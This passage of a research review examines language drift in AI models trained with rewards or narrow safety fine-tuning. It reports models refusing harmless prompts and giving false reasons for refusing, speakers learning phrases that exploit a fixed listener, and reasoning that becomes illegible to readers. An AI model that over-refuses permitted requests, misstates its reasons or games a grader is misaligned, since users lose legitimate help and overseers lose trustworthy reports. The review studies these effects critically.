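| Speaker | People, after joint training | People, after training with fixed listener | Fixed listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward fine-tuning with KL penalty | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Captions and reward together | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
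| Product-of-experts reranker | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

Two speakers became 5 or 6 points easier for people to understand. The other changes were small enough to be chance. But the fixed listener still did clearly better than people with every speaker except the noisy-channel reranker. Before the speakers were trained, it had done slightly worse than people on the plain captioner's messages. The speakers had apparently learned what worked on this particular listener. Even a fixed listener may respond to some phrases in ways that people don't, and a reward can teach a speaker to use those phrases.

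Later work with fixed listeners has mostly been encouraging. In *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023) rewarded a captioner when a frozen image-search model could find the right picture from its caption. They then asked people to pick the picture out of ten similar ones. People chose correctly 36.2% of the time with the original captioner's captions, 42.8% with captions taken from the web, and 47.6% with the new captions. The new captions' BLEU score against the web captions was lower, at 3.92 compared with 7.32 for the original ones. The captioner had replaced vague web captions with plain descriptions that people found more useful, but this would have looked like serious drift in a test of similarity to human text.

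Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, trained a modern vision-language model with several fixed listeners and reward schemes. Five of the eight resulting speakers did better with people than the original model, and the best raised human success from 75.2% to 86.0%. One speaker improved from 45.7% to 52.1% with a separate machine listener but fell from 75.2% to 73.9% with people. Wright and Suhr take this as a sign that some of its behaviour was harder for people to understand. But the drop is small, and it might have happened simply because the speaker's descriptions became vaguer when it cut them from about 15 words to 4.

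A machine listener can also understand a speaker better than people do when nobody has trained the speaker for the game. In *Communication breakdown*, Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues (2022) gave an ordinary captioner's descriptions of video frames to an image-search model and to people. Each had to pick the right frame from ten nearly identical ones. On a set of examples chosen so that the model succeeded half the time, people succeeded only 12.8% of the time, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. The captions were in plain English but often inaccurate. The captioner and the search model used the same kind of image encoder, so they may have shared errors that helped the search model interpret the captions.

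The researchers did not train either network further in that experiment, so no drift occurred. The result shows why a gap measured only after training is hard to interpret. The control with human captions avoids this problem by comparing the gap across three amounts of training.

Conventions are also not harmful in themselves. People often form them, as when they shorten "the eighth floor patio" to "the patio" once both know which one they mean. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a speaker to do this with a simulated listener that stayed fixed while the speaker learned. In games with photographs, its messages to people became 41% shorter over repeated rounds, while people's success rose by about 15%. These listeners could pick up the convention because they saw the earlier messages and learned the right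 answer after each guess. Lazaridou and colleagues' human listeners could not, because their speakers had formed any conventions before the test.

### Testing for a change in meaning

People wrote the captions in Lazaridou and colleagues' control, so the captions would pass a perplexity test, a grammar check and a comparison with human captions of the same picture. The private readings became visible only when people had to use the captions to pick a picture.

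Another language model is not a safe substitute for these people. Sullivan and Koller measured drift by whether other models could follow a model's reasoning, which is practical on a large scale. But if models can extract information from text that people find useless, as the image-search model did, this test could overestimate how well people would understand the reasoning.

People can read fluent text without knowing how the model uses it, so asking them whether a text makes sense isn't enough either. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed 80 people readable reasoning from two language models and asked them which of four earlier sentences would change a later one if removed. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The study didn't compare the models with versions from before reasoning training, so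 it doesn't show that training caused the mismatch.

Changes in individual words are easier to test, provided there are many examples of each word. In *NeLLCom-Lex*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2025) trained a speaker and a listener on English colour names, then rewarded both for identifying colours together. For each name, they measured the distance between the average colour the speaker used it for and the average colour people used it for. The mean distance rose from 20.3 before the rewards to 47.3 afterwards. In one case, a speaker that had called a greenish colour "olive" began to call it "purple". Every message was still a real English colour word, so a spelling or vocabulary check would not have detected the change.

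The size of that increase is harder to interpret because the speaker used about 13 different names before the rewards and 35 afterwards. The second average therefore includes more names, some of which the speaker may never have learned well. Comparing only the names it used both times would measure drift more accurately.

In *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026) propose a test that would work for words such as "high-risk". Two agents judge whether a term applies to each of a series of cases, and the term passes only if they rarely contradict each other. Because the test allows for the limited number of cases, a term with no contradictions would still need 52 cases to pass under their simulation's settings of a 5% limit on contradictions and 95% confidence. In a content-moderation task, limiting two fine-tuned language models to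 terms that had passed reduced their disagreements by 51%.

This test can't detect a change that both agents share. If a speaker and listener had both learned to use "tree" for "ground", they would agree on every case. The test can find such drift only if one of the two judges is a person or the reference model from before training. Even then, it would miss the problem with "Mike has a hat", because everyone would agree that the sentence is true of both pictures.

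## Why does a reward leave language free to change?

Two agents that change the meaning of a word together may lose no reward. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) shows this with a small game. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends one of two messages, "push red" or "push blue". An executor, who can't see the shape, reads the message and pushes a red or a blue button. Both agents earn a point if the button is red for the triangle or blue for the square.

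The agents can earn every point in this game by using English. But suppose they both swap the meanings of "red" and "blue". The instructor now sends "push blue" for the triangle, and the executor responds by pushing the red button. The agents still earn every point, because the reward depends only on the shape and the button.

Let $I$ be the probability that the instructor sends the message an English speaker would send, and $E$ the probability that the executor pushes the button the message names. The agents earn the point with probability

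$$IE + (1-I)(1-E).$$

This is 1 when both agents always use English ($I = E = 1$) or when both always use the swapped code ($I = E = 0$). It is 0 if only one of them has swapped the words.

The reward therefore permits the swapped code but does not lead fluent agents to it. If both agents follow English 90% of the time, they succeed 82% of the time and can do better by returning to English.

Jacob and colleagues proved that a badly prepared pair, one whose $I + E$ starts below 1, always ends training with the swapped code. Suppose the executor follows English 60% of the time ($E = 0.6$), but the instructor does so only 30% of the time ($I = 0.3$). The executor slightly prefers English, while the instructor more strongly prefers the swapped code. Each adapts to the other, but the executor changes faster, and both end up with the wrong meanings.

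### One language for several tasks

People use the same words for many purposes, and Jacob and colleagues suspected that this helps keep meanings stable. They added a second game with the colours reversed, so that the triangle needed the blue button. Each game had its own instructor, but a single executor played both.

Suppose both instructors start by sending "push blue" for the triangle 70% of the time. This habit pulls the executor away from English in the original game but towards it in the reversed game, where "push blue" is the correct English message for the triangle. The two effects cancel out, so the executor keeps its slight preference for English long enough for both instructors to learn from it. Jacob and colleagues proved that the agents always end up with English if the executor's initial preference for English is above 50% and the instructors start alike.

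The swapped code would still earn full reward in both games. Sharing the executor only removes the starting points from which training would reach it. The proof also covers only the simplest possible agents, each with one adjustable number.

Jacob and colleagues then tried the idea in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which players build armies of archers, dragons and other units. The instructor chose from the 500 instructions human players used most often, so its messages could drift in meaning but not in grammar. The agents first learned to imitate people, then trained by RL with a reward for winning. In the multitask version, three instructors shared one executor, and each instructor played under different rules about which units beat which.

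To measure drift, the researchers gave the executor instructions that named a unit and recorded how often it built a different one. The error rates for all the units added up to 2.98 after training under one set of rules, and 1.98 after training under three. "Swordman" shifted more than other words. Jacob and colleagues point out that spearmen are slightly stronger under the original rules, so an executor that builds spearmen when told to build swordmen has an advantage, and training rewards it for learning the wrong meaning.

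They also paired the executors with instructors they had not trained with. One instructor had trained only by imitating people, and the others had trained under different rules.

| Unfamiliar instructor | Executor trained on one set of rules: wins (%) | Same, with three times as many games: wins (%) | Executor trained on three sets of rules: wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates people | 48.4 | 59.2 | 60.7 |
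| Trained under rules D | 74.8 | 85.9 | 88.3 |
| Trained under rules E | 57.5 | 68.7 | 72.9 |
| Trained under rules F | 73.2 | 83.8 | 87.3 |

With every instructor, the shared executor won more often than the executor in the first column of results, but it had also played three times as many games. Its lead over an executor that had played the same number of games was only 1.5 to 4.2 points. Multitask training seems to have helped, though much less than one might expect from the proof for the button game.

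### A grader that never receives harmless prompts

A chat model uses one language for an enormous number of tasks, which should help to hold its meanings in place. Narrow fine-tuning removes most of those tasks from training. Suppose a developer trains a model by RL on harmful prompts alone, and a fixed grader scores each reply for safety. The model's objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{harmful prompts}}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\text{safety score of } y],$$

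where $\pi$ is the model, $x$ a prompt and $y$ a reply.

Two versions of the model could give identical replies to every harmful prompt but use words differently in harmless conversations. When a user asks about a parking sign, one version answers that parking there on Sundays is illegal. The other answers that it is "unsafe", and uses "unsafe" to mean "illegal" in every other harmless conversation. Both versions get the same score because the grader never receives the harmless conversations.

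Language can drift this way without a partner that adapts. In the button game, fluent agents lost points as soon as one of them began to swap words, which kept them close to English. A model that changes its replies to harmless prompts loses no reward, whatever the size of the change. It gains none either, so any change must have another cause, most likely the effect of refusal training on the shared weights.

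Developers can narrow this gap by scoring harmless prompts as well, as Mu and colleagues did at OpenAI with requests close to the boundary. A gap can also exist within a single output if the grader scores the final answer but not the reasoning before it. In the *SAVeR²* experiments, two standard RL methods, PPO and GRPO, made reasoning models' final answers safe but not their reasoning.

### When the reward ignores the reasoning

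Sullivan and Koller analyse this gap mathematically. Their model $\pi$ produces a reasoning text $z$ and an answer $y$ for each prompt $x$. Written out, their definition of language drift is

$$LD(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right],$$

where $P$ is the distribution of reasoning and answers in human language. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward is

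$$R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\, \pi(y \mid x, z)\right],$$

with $y$ now standing for the correct answer. The sum runs over every possible reasoning text. Only the total probability of the correct answer counts, whichever text leads to it.

Suppose a sum has only two possible texts: "3 + 4 = 7", which people write 99% of the time, and some nonsense, which they write 1% of the time. If the trained model writes "3 + 4 = 7" only 1% of the time, its drift is about 4.5. If it writes it once in a million times, its drift is about 13.6. It earns full reward in both cases as long as it still answers "7".

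Sullivan and Koller's first theorem generalises this example. From any starting model, there is a sequence of models whose reward never falls and whose drift eventually exceeds any limit. To prove it, they mix the starting model with one that always writes the reasoning people would be least likely to write, followed by the best answer. Increasing the share of the second model raises the drift without lowering the reward.

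This proves that drift can grow without limit, but not that training would ever cause it to. Unbounded drift is also less bad than it sounds, because a reader could hardly tell the model with a drift of 4.5 from the one with a drift of 13.6. Both almost always write nonsense.

### How much does SFT guarantee?

SFT scores every token of the example texts, including their reasoning. Sullivan and Koller consider any SFT run in which the model never fits its training data worse than it did at the start. A model that gave almost no probability to the reasoning in that data would fit it very badly, so this condition stops the model from moving arbitrarily far from the data. In their second theorem, they use this to prove a finite limit on drift from human language.

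The proof assumes that the data distribution gives some probability to every possible text for every possible prompt. This is convenient for the mathematics but a poor description of a small safety dataset. One factor in the limit is

$$r_D = \max_x \frac{P(x)}{D(x)},$$

the largest ratio between how common a prompt is in ordinary use and how common it is in the training data. If harmless prompts make up 99% of ordinary use but only 0.1% of the data, this factor is at least 990. If the data contain no harmless prompts, the limit disappears. Another factor grows in the same way when the data contain few of the replies that people would actually give, as with 1,000 near-identical refusals.

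In a simplified model, SFT on narrow data can erase old behaviour completely. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a mixture of two bell curves, one for old behaviour and one for new. When the training data contain only new behaviour, the best fit gives the old behaviour a weight of zero. If some of the data show the old behaviour, the best fit gives it a weight equal to its share of the data. A real chat model is less constrained, because it can learn to refuse one prompt and answer another. But SFT on refusals alone gives it no examples of prompts it should still answer.

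### Does limiting drift cost reward?

Sullivan and Koller show in their third theorem that whatever limit a developer sets on drift, a looser limit would allow a higher maximum reward. They conclude that developers may have to accept increasing drift if they want to keep improving models with this kind of RL.

The proof is less alarming than its conclusion because a model can drift just by making fewer mistakes, without any change in its reasoning text. Suppose people answer a question correctly 95% of the time and make a particular mistake 5% of the time. A model that matches them exactly has no drift. If it answers correctly 99% of the time, its drift is about 0.04, and at 99.9% it is about 0.15. A model that never makes the mistake has infinite drift, because it gives zero probability to something people sometimes write.

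Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the theorem can hold when only the answers change, but argue that this still counts as language drift. They give the example of a problem that people usually get wrong. If a model kept the usual faulty reasoning but followed it with the right answer, the reasoning would no longer mean what it used to. That is true, but the model could also write correct reasoning that people would understand but rarely think of. Under their definition this is drift too, although nobody would want to prevent it.

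The theorem also doesn't determine how much reward is lost under a given limit. In the example above, very little drift is enough to gain nearly all the available reward. Sullivan and Koller agree that the trade-off probably depends on the task. They did not test the theorem empirically, but they cite DeepSeek's report that its R1 model performed worse when training also rewarded it for reasoning in a single language.

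Other results suggest that, in practice, models can reason legibly with little or no loss of accuracy. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an experiment in which a small model stopped reasoning in the intended language when it was rewarded only for accuracy. Adding a reward for using the right language fixed this without reducing accuracy. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) rewarded models when another model could work out the answer from their reasoning without seeing the question. The reasoning became clearer, and accuracy stayed about the same. These rewards did not limit KL divergence from human language, so the results don't contradict the theorem.

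### The arithmetic experiment

Sullivan and Koller tested whether RL causes more drift than SFT on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with written solutions. They used three base models (models without instruction training) with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained each by SFT on the solutions and by RL that rewarded correct final answers, with five random seeds per method.

Since the researchers couldn't calculate drift directly, they measured how easily other models could follow the reasoning. They cut each reasoning text off at ten points, from the beginning to nine-tenths of the way through. Three small chat models read each fragment, without the question, and guessed the answer, right or wrong, that the trained model had gone on to give. The researchers subtracted the readers' success on SFT reasoning from their success on RL reasoning and calculated the area under the curve.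 A negative area means the RL reasoning was harder to follow.

| Model | Accuracy before training (%) | After RL (%) | After SFT (%) | Area difference, best versions | Area difference, equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8 | 23 | 32 | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma | 3 | 12 | 24 | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen | 61 | 79 | 63 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

RL reasoning was less legible for Llama and Gemma, but not for Qwen. The differences held when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy, but they are probably modest. If each cut counts as one step along the curve, as the other areas in the paper suggest, −0.24 corresponds to an average gap of about 3 percentage points in the readers' success.

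The comparison also leaves out the models as they were before training, so it shows that the two methods led to different language but not how far either moved the models from their original language. SFT taught the models to imitate clear written solutions, which may have made their reasoning more legible than it was at the start. RL could then look worse by comparison even if it did not make the reasoning less legible.

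Some of the RL texts use words strangely. In one problem, a man adopts a dog and a groomer offers him a 30% discount on a $100 grooming. After RL, Llama wrote "The cost of the dog is $100", then reached the correct answer of $70. Sullivan and Koller read this as a change in what the words refer to. But a single sentence could also be an ordinary mistake, as with the misplaced tent in Lazaridou and colleagues' picture game.

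In a second test, models read reasoning written by others of the same type, trained by the same method with different seeds. RL-trained Llama and Gemma models followed such reasoning less well than their SFT-trained counterparts did, with area differences of −0.17 and −0.09. Sullivan and Koller infer that each RL run had drifted in its own direction. For Qwen, the difference was 0.56 in favour of RL.

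### RL's Razor

RL caused more drift than SFT, although Shenfeld and colleagues found that RL tends to stay near the starting model, a tendency they named RL's Razor. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. The RL runs had no KL penalty, yet the model's scores on unrelated tests hardly changed as it learned. With SFT, the model reached similar scores on the new tasks but lost much more of its earlier ability.

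RL seems to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) mainly because it trains on text the model wrote itself. Shenfeld and colleagues tested a version of RL that learned only from correct outputs and never lowered the probability of wrong ones, and it preserved earlier abilities as well as standard RL did. In a small image-classification task, they worked out which correct labels would require the least change from the starting model. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL.

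Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. One of their tasks was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. RL raised the larger Llama model's accuracy by 60.4 points, with no loss on other tests. SFT raised it by 25.5 points, but the average score on other tests fell by 36.4 points. Two of those tests measured safety, so the fall may partly reflect safety erosion.

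Chen and colleagues also compared the models' answers to ordinary chat requests with GPT-4's. The original Llama model won 41.6% of these comparisons. It won 42.0% after RL on Countdown and none after SFT on Countdown. This shows that narrow SFT can badly damage a model's performance outside its subject, but not that any word had changed meaning. A model that replied to everything with arithmetic would also lose every comparison.

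### Can the novelty of a task explain the difference?

A result in Shenfeld and colleagues' appendix helps to connect the two findings. If the starting model succeeds on a task with probability $p$, then any model $q$ that always succeeds must satisfy

$$D_{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_0) \ge -\ln p,$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. At a starting success rate of 50%, the minimum movement is 0.69. At 1% it is 4.6. The closest successful model keeps all the successful outputs in their original proportions and drops the rest. Under idealised conditions, Shenfeld and colleagues proved that RL ends up at the closest successful model it can represent. They note that neural networks don't generally meet these conditions.

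Dropping the failures can make odd language rarer or more common, depending on the task. A model might reason in ordinary English 99% of the time and in an odd shorthand 1% of the time. On an easy task, English might succeed 90% of the time and the shorthand 50%. If training keeps only the successes, the shorthand's share of the remaining attempts falls to about 0.6%. On a hard task, English might succeed only 1% of the time and the shorthand still 50%, so the shorthand's share rises to about 34%.

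Sullivan and Koller propose that RL mostly makes a model's existing solutions more frequent when it can already solve a task, but that a novel task requires it to discover new behaviour, and new language may come with it. They point out that the base Qwen model often solved the problem but then kept writing new questions and answers, so its last answer was wrong. Much of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma, by contrast, could solve very few problems at the start.

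This fits Sullivan and Koller's results, but three models are not much evidence for a general rule. Gemma started with lower accuracy than Llama but drifted less. They suggest that Gemma succeeded too rarely to learn much from the reward.

Overall distance from the starting model doesn't explain the pattern either. The reward counted only the last answer, and by that measure Qwen improved from 20% to 79%. An improvement from $p$ to $q$ requires a divergence of at least

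$$q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

If we treat the accuracies as success rates, the minimum change is about 0.80 for Qwen, 0.38 for Llama and 0.19 for Gemma. Qwen had to change the most, yet its reasoning was as legible after RL as after SFT. A model can change a lot by learning when to stop, without changing how it uses words.

Chen and colleagues likewise found only a moderate correlation, 0.52, between forgetting and the KL divergence from the starting model. In a simulation, a model trained with RL began to forget old behaviour when the new target was far from anything it already did. This supports the idea that novelty matters, though the simulation used bell curves rather than text.

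The results of Yu and colleagues fit the novelty explanation less well. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on 40 puzzles and similar tasks, rewarding only correct answers. To test the model's reasoning, they removed the answer from it and checked whether another model would reach the same conclusion with and without the original question. The reasoning became less sufficient in 17 of the 40 tasks and improved reliably only where accuracy had risen by more than 50 points. If learning a lot were enough to cause drift, the reasoning should have worsened most on those tasks.

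Yu and colleagues found that the model often did not need its reasoning. On tasks where the reasoning became unclear and did not matter to the answer, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well. In a task about rearranging grids of numbers, for example, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan. The reward preserves reasoning only if the model has to write it properly to succeed. A novel task may therefore encourage new language, but it may also require the model to spell out its steps.

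### Does the account carry over to safety training?

Like the objectives in the games and the arithmetic experiment, the objective in safety training can leave much of the model's language unscored. In other ways, safety training is quite different.

Refusal SFT trains the model to reproduce each word of the refusal, and of the reasoning if the examples include any, so the model has little freedom to invent new language there. The danger is drift in the kinds of text that the data leave out. Chen and colleagues' Countdown result suggests that this danger is real, but it came from training on arithmetic.

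Refusing is also rarely a new skill. Before safety training, Huang and colleagues' reasoning model already responded safely about 40% of the time. If that rate were the same for every prompt, the minimum movement needed to make every response safe would be about 0.9. For their ordinary chat model, which responded safely about 83% of the time, it would be about 0.2. RL should be able to reinforce these familiar replies without changing the model's language much.

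A safety grader usually stays fixed, so unlike agent B in the translation game, it can't learn to accept a new meaning. But if the developer keeps retraining the grader on the model's replies, the grader and the model can adapt to each other much as the agents in that game did.

*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) provides the nearest direct comparison of SFT and RL for safety training in reasoning models. SFT on the STAR-1 dataset largely preserved a 7-billion-parameter model's results in a mathematics competition but lowered its score on graduate-level science questions. SFT on two other safety datasets reduced performance more. RL on STAR-1 prompts improved safety and slightly improved the mathematics results.

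RL's Razor would predict this, but Jia and colleagues also used a KL penalty and gave the grader both the reasoning and the answer, and either choice could have protected the model. They measured reasoning ability, not language, so the experiment can't show whether any meanings changed.

SFT may do less damage if the examples resemble what the model would write anyway. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), a reasoning model generates its own safe replies and is then trained on them with SFT. With a very small Qwen model, this produced better safety than GRPO and comparable reasoning. The training text may therefore matter more than whether the method is SFT or RL.

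Taken together, the theory and the experiments lead to different predictions for different kinds of safety training:

| Safety training | Language most exposed to change | Predicted drift |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on varied safe replies and ordinary conversations | Subjects missing from the data | Little |
| SFT on near-identical refusals | Replies to harmless prompts | Little in the refusals, possibly much elsewhere |
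| RL towards familiar refusals, with a fixed grader that scores the whole output | Replies to harmless prompts | Little |
| RL towards safe answers the model rarely finds, with only the final answer scored | Reasoning | Much, unless the model needs clear reasoning to succeed |
| RL with a grader that keeps adapting to the model | Any wording the two can reinterpret together | Much |

These predictions depend on more than how narrow the training is. The GPT-5 training that Yuan and colleagues describe has a broader objective than refusal, but finding an answer that is both safe and helpful may be much harder than refusing, and the RL stage doesn't score the reasoning separately. The theory therefore predicts more drift in the reasoning than RL towards simple refusals would cause. The earlier SFT stage might prevent some of this drift. When Yu and colleagues gave their model just 64 examples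 of clear reasoning before RL, its reasoning became more sufficient during RL instead of less.

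## Does narrow safety fine-tuning damage meaning?

Researchers have rarely measured structural, semantic or pragmatic drift in the same model before and after safety training. Sullivan and Koller measured drift in reasoning text, but their training rewarded correct answers, not safety. Studies of safety training usually count refusals, harmful replies or correct answers to exam questions, and a change in any of these can have several causes. The best measurements of meaning come from models that match text with pictures, because a sentence whose meaning has changed will retrieve a different picture.

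### Four explanations for the same reply

Suppose someone asks a chat model how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program written in the language Python. The model replies that it can't help with killing. Safety training could have led to this reply in at least four ways:

- The word's meaning may have changed, so that the model takes "kill" to mean taking a life even in a sentence about software. This would be semantic drift.
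- The model may understand the sentence as well as before but refuse at a lower level of risk.
- It may have forgotten a little of everything, including how to use context to interpret a word.
- It may have learned a reply template, a fixed form of answer that it now gives to any prompt resembling the training examples.

The first two are especially easy to confuse. In a simplified picture, the model estimates how harmful a request $x$ is and refuses if the estimate exceeds a threshold:

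$$h(x) > t.$$

A change in the meaning of "kill" raises $h$ for the question about Python, while greater caution lowers $t$. Either can produce the refusal, so we can't determine which one changed by counting refusals.

### Over-refusal

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built *XSTest*, a test of over-refusal that researchers still use. They wrote 250 safe prompts of ten kinds, including figures of speech, violent acts in video games and requests to define alarming words. They also wrote 200 unsafe prompts by making small changes to the safe ones. They then sorted the replies of three chat models by hand, labelling those that mixed refusing with answering as partial refusals.

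| Model | Safe prompts, full refusal (%) | Safe prompts, partial refusal (%) | Unsafe prompts, full refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with original system prompt | 38.0 | 21.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama 2 without system prompt | 14.0 | 15.6 | 97.5 |
| Mistral without system prompt | 0.8 | 0.8 | 23.5 |
| Mistral with safety system prompt | 9.6 | 9.2 | 87.5 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4 | 2.0 | 97.5 |

Röttger and colleagues blame "lexical overfitting", oversensitivity to particular words. They suspect that words like "killing" rarely appeared in a harmless sense in Llama 2's safety training data, but they couldn't check because Meta had not published the data.

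A model can be oversensitive to a word and still interpret it correctly. Removing the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, cut Llama 2's full refusals of safe prompts from 38% to 14%. The weights didn't change, so they still contained the knowledge needed to respond properly to many of these prompts. Adding a safety system prompt to Mistral made it refuse more of both the safe and unsafe prompts, as a lower threshold for refusal would.

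Some of the refusals also show that the model had understood the question. When asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, Llama 2 declined to explain this "whether in a video game or in real life". It partly refused 17 of the 25 questions containing figures of speech, objecting to the literal meaning and then answering the intended question. For example, when asked how to kill time at an airport, it said it would not "promote any harmful or illegal activities", then suggested ways to pass the time there.

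The requests for definitions are the closest to a direct test of meaning. Without the system prompt, Llama 2 refused one of these 25 requests, but fully or partly refused 18 of the 25 prompts that placed a violent act in a safe context, such as a game or a film. The two sets use different words, so the comparison is imperfect, but the results are consistent with Llama 2 having learned what violent words mean and tending to refuse requests that use them.

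A few replies look more like real misreadings. Llama 2 responded to a question about buying a can of coke with a warning about illegal drugs. But Mistral made a similar mistake without its safety prompt, warning that it could be dangerous to make someone "explode with laughter". Mistral's developers describe that version as intentionally unmoderated, so a model doesn't need much safety training to misread a figure of speech. Röttger and colleagues didn't test any model before its safety training, so we can't tell whether the training made such mistakes more common.

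Llama 2 also gave false reasons for refusing. With the original system prompt, it said that asking how to blow up a balloon was not meaningful, but it answered the same question when the researchers removed the prompt. Such errors are to be expected when the training objective scores the refusal and ignores the explanation. They reflect a loss of honesty or accuracy, but the model's answer without the prompt shows that it had not lost the meaning of "blow up".

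These results shouldn't be called language drift, because a lower threshold for refusing explains most of them. The wording of some comes from a template. For example, nearly all of GPT-4's full refusals consisted of the same short apology.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gave six models 5,914 harmless prompts, mostly from published over-refusal tests, and found the classic tests close to saturated. These tests therefore do little to distinguish current models, and a good score on them is weak evidence of how a model will handle less familiar requests.

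Researchers have moved on to specialised subjects and other kinds of input. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 19 leading models on biology research prompts and concluded that the refusal rate ranks them wrongly. It also uses Youden's $J$, which in this setting is

$$J = \text{share of harmful prompts refused} - \text{share of harmless prompts refused}.$$

By this measure, Llama 2 scores 0.62 on XSTest with the system prompt and 0.84 without it, based on its full refusals. *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test of 12 models that take audio input, also combines the two refusal rates into a single score. Such scores show when a model appears safe because it refuses nearly everything. They don't distinguish changed meaning from excessive caution, since either can make a model refuse more harmless prompts.

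### Does more safety data cause more refusals?

If safety training causes over-refusal, more safety training should cause more of it. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) varied the amount in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, a study of safety erosion. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on 20,000 ordinary instructions and added between 50 and 1,000 safety examples to limit the erosion. A separate model scored the harmfulness of the replies from 0 to 4.

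| Safety examples added at random | Harmfulness score | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 50.7 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 27.4 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 14.4 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 8.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 7.1 |

Most of the benefit came from the first 500 safety examples, but the models refused noticeably more of XSTest's safe prompts as more were added. This result concerns a side effect of safety data rather than erosion. It is better evidence of cause than a comparison of different companies' models, because the researchers changed the amount of safety data and kept the starting model and ordinary instructions the same.

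General forgetting is an unlikely cause. The models' helpfulness scores on ordinary instructions stayed about the same after the researchers added 50 safety examples, whichever type they used. They didn't report whether this held with 1,000. The result fits a lower threshold or a learned template, but could also fit a change in meaning, because XSTest's prompts were chosen for their dangerous-sounding words.

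The training examples may also teach over-refusal directly. One asks for research on the laws on store robberies in Kentucky, and the target answer is "No, robbery is illegal in Kentucky", followed by advice to earn a living legally. Pham and colleagues classify this as a refusal of a safe instruction, and their more selective methods keep only refusals of harmful requests. A model that learned to imitate this example would mistake a question about the law for a plan to rob a store, but it would have copied that mistake from its training data.

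The 20,000 ordinary instructions make this a fairly mild test of narrow training. Training on the same 1,000 safety examples alone might do more damage.

### Losses in reasoning

The safety tax that Huang and colleagues measured is much larger than most over-refusal effects. After their main experiment on the reasoning model s1.1, they repeated both kinds of safety training (direct refusals and the longer SafeChain examples) on two other reasoning models built on the same chat model. The table shows accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

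| Reasoning model | Accuracy before (%) | After direct refusals (%) | After SafeChain (%) | Harmful answers before (%) | After direct refusals (%) | After SafeChain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | 58.6 | 35.4 | 51.5 | 60.4 | 0.8 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek | 55.6 | 40.4 | 54.5 | 50.7 | 6.3 | 42.1 |
| LIMO | 49.5 | 34.8 | 41.4 | 29.5 | 1.2 | 30.5 |

A lower threshold for refusing can't easily explain these losses, unless the models refused science and mathematics questions. A learned template better explains the effect of fine-tuning on the near-identical direct refusals. On 500 mathematics problems, s1.1's accuracy fell from 91.6% to 48.8% after fine-tuning on direct refusals, but only to 87.4% after fine-tuning on SafeChain. A model that had learned to stop thinking early would do badly on problems that need many steps. Researchers could test this by making the model reason at length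 and seeing whether its accuracy recovers.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better balance of safety and reasoning ability. Brevity is therefore probably not the whole problem with Huang and colleagues' examples, and the sameness of those examples may have mattered more.

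The smaller losses after SafeChain look more like general forgetting. LIMO lost 8 points of accuracy without becoming safer, so a safety gain does not explain the loss. DeepSeek lost only 1 point. SafeChain's text came from a related DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suspect that familiar text does less damage. Part of s1.1's 7-point average loss may be noise, because one of the three tests has only 30 problems and the model's 10-point drop on that test amounts to three problems.

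In one example, Huang and colleagues asked s1.1 to translate an English swear word into Spanish. Before safety training, the model reasoned at great length and considered several wrong candidates before finding the right word. After training on SafeChain, it still offered vulgar words but missed the right one. It didn't refuse, so a change in its refusal threshold doesn't explain the error. The model could have lost some Spanish vocabulary, or it could have reasoned less carefully, as Huang and colleagues think. One answer to a question that was already difficult for the original model isn't enough to show which explanation is correct.

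Broader alignment training can also reduce language skills. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier study found that RL from human feedback worsened translation, reading comprehension and question answering. These tasks test language more directly than mathematics does, but human feedback usually covers much more than safety. A lower translation score could also come from general forgetting.

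The safety tax is therefore a real loss of ability but not, on this evidence, language drift.

### When a sentence brings up a different picture

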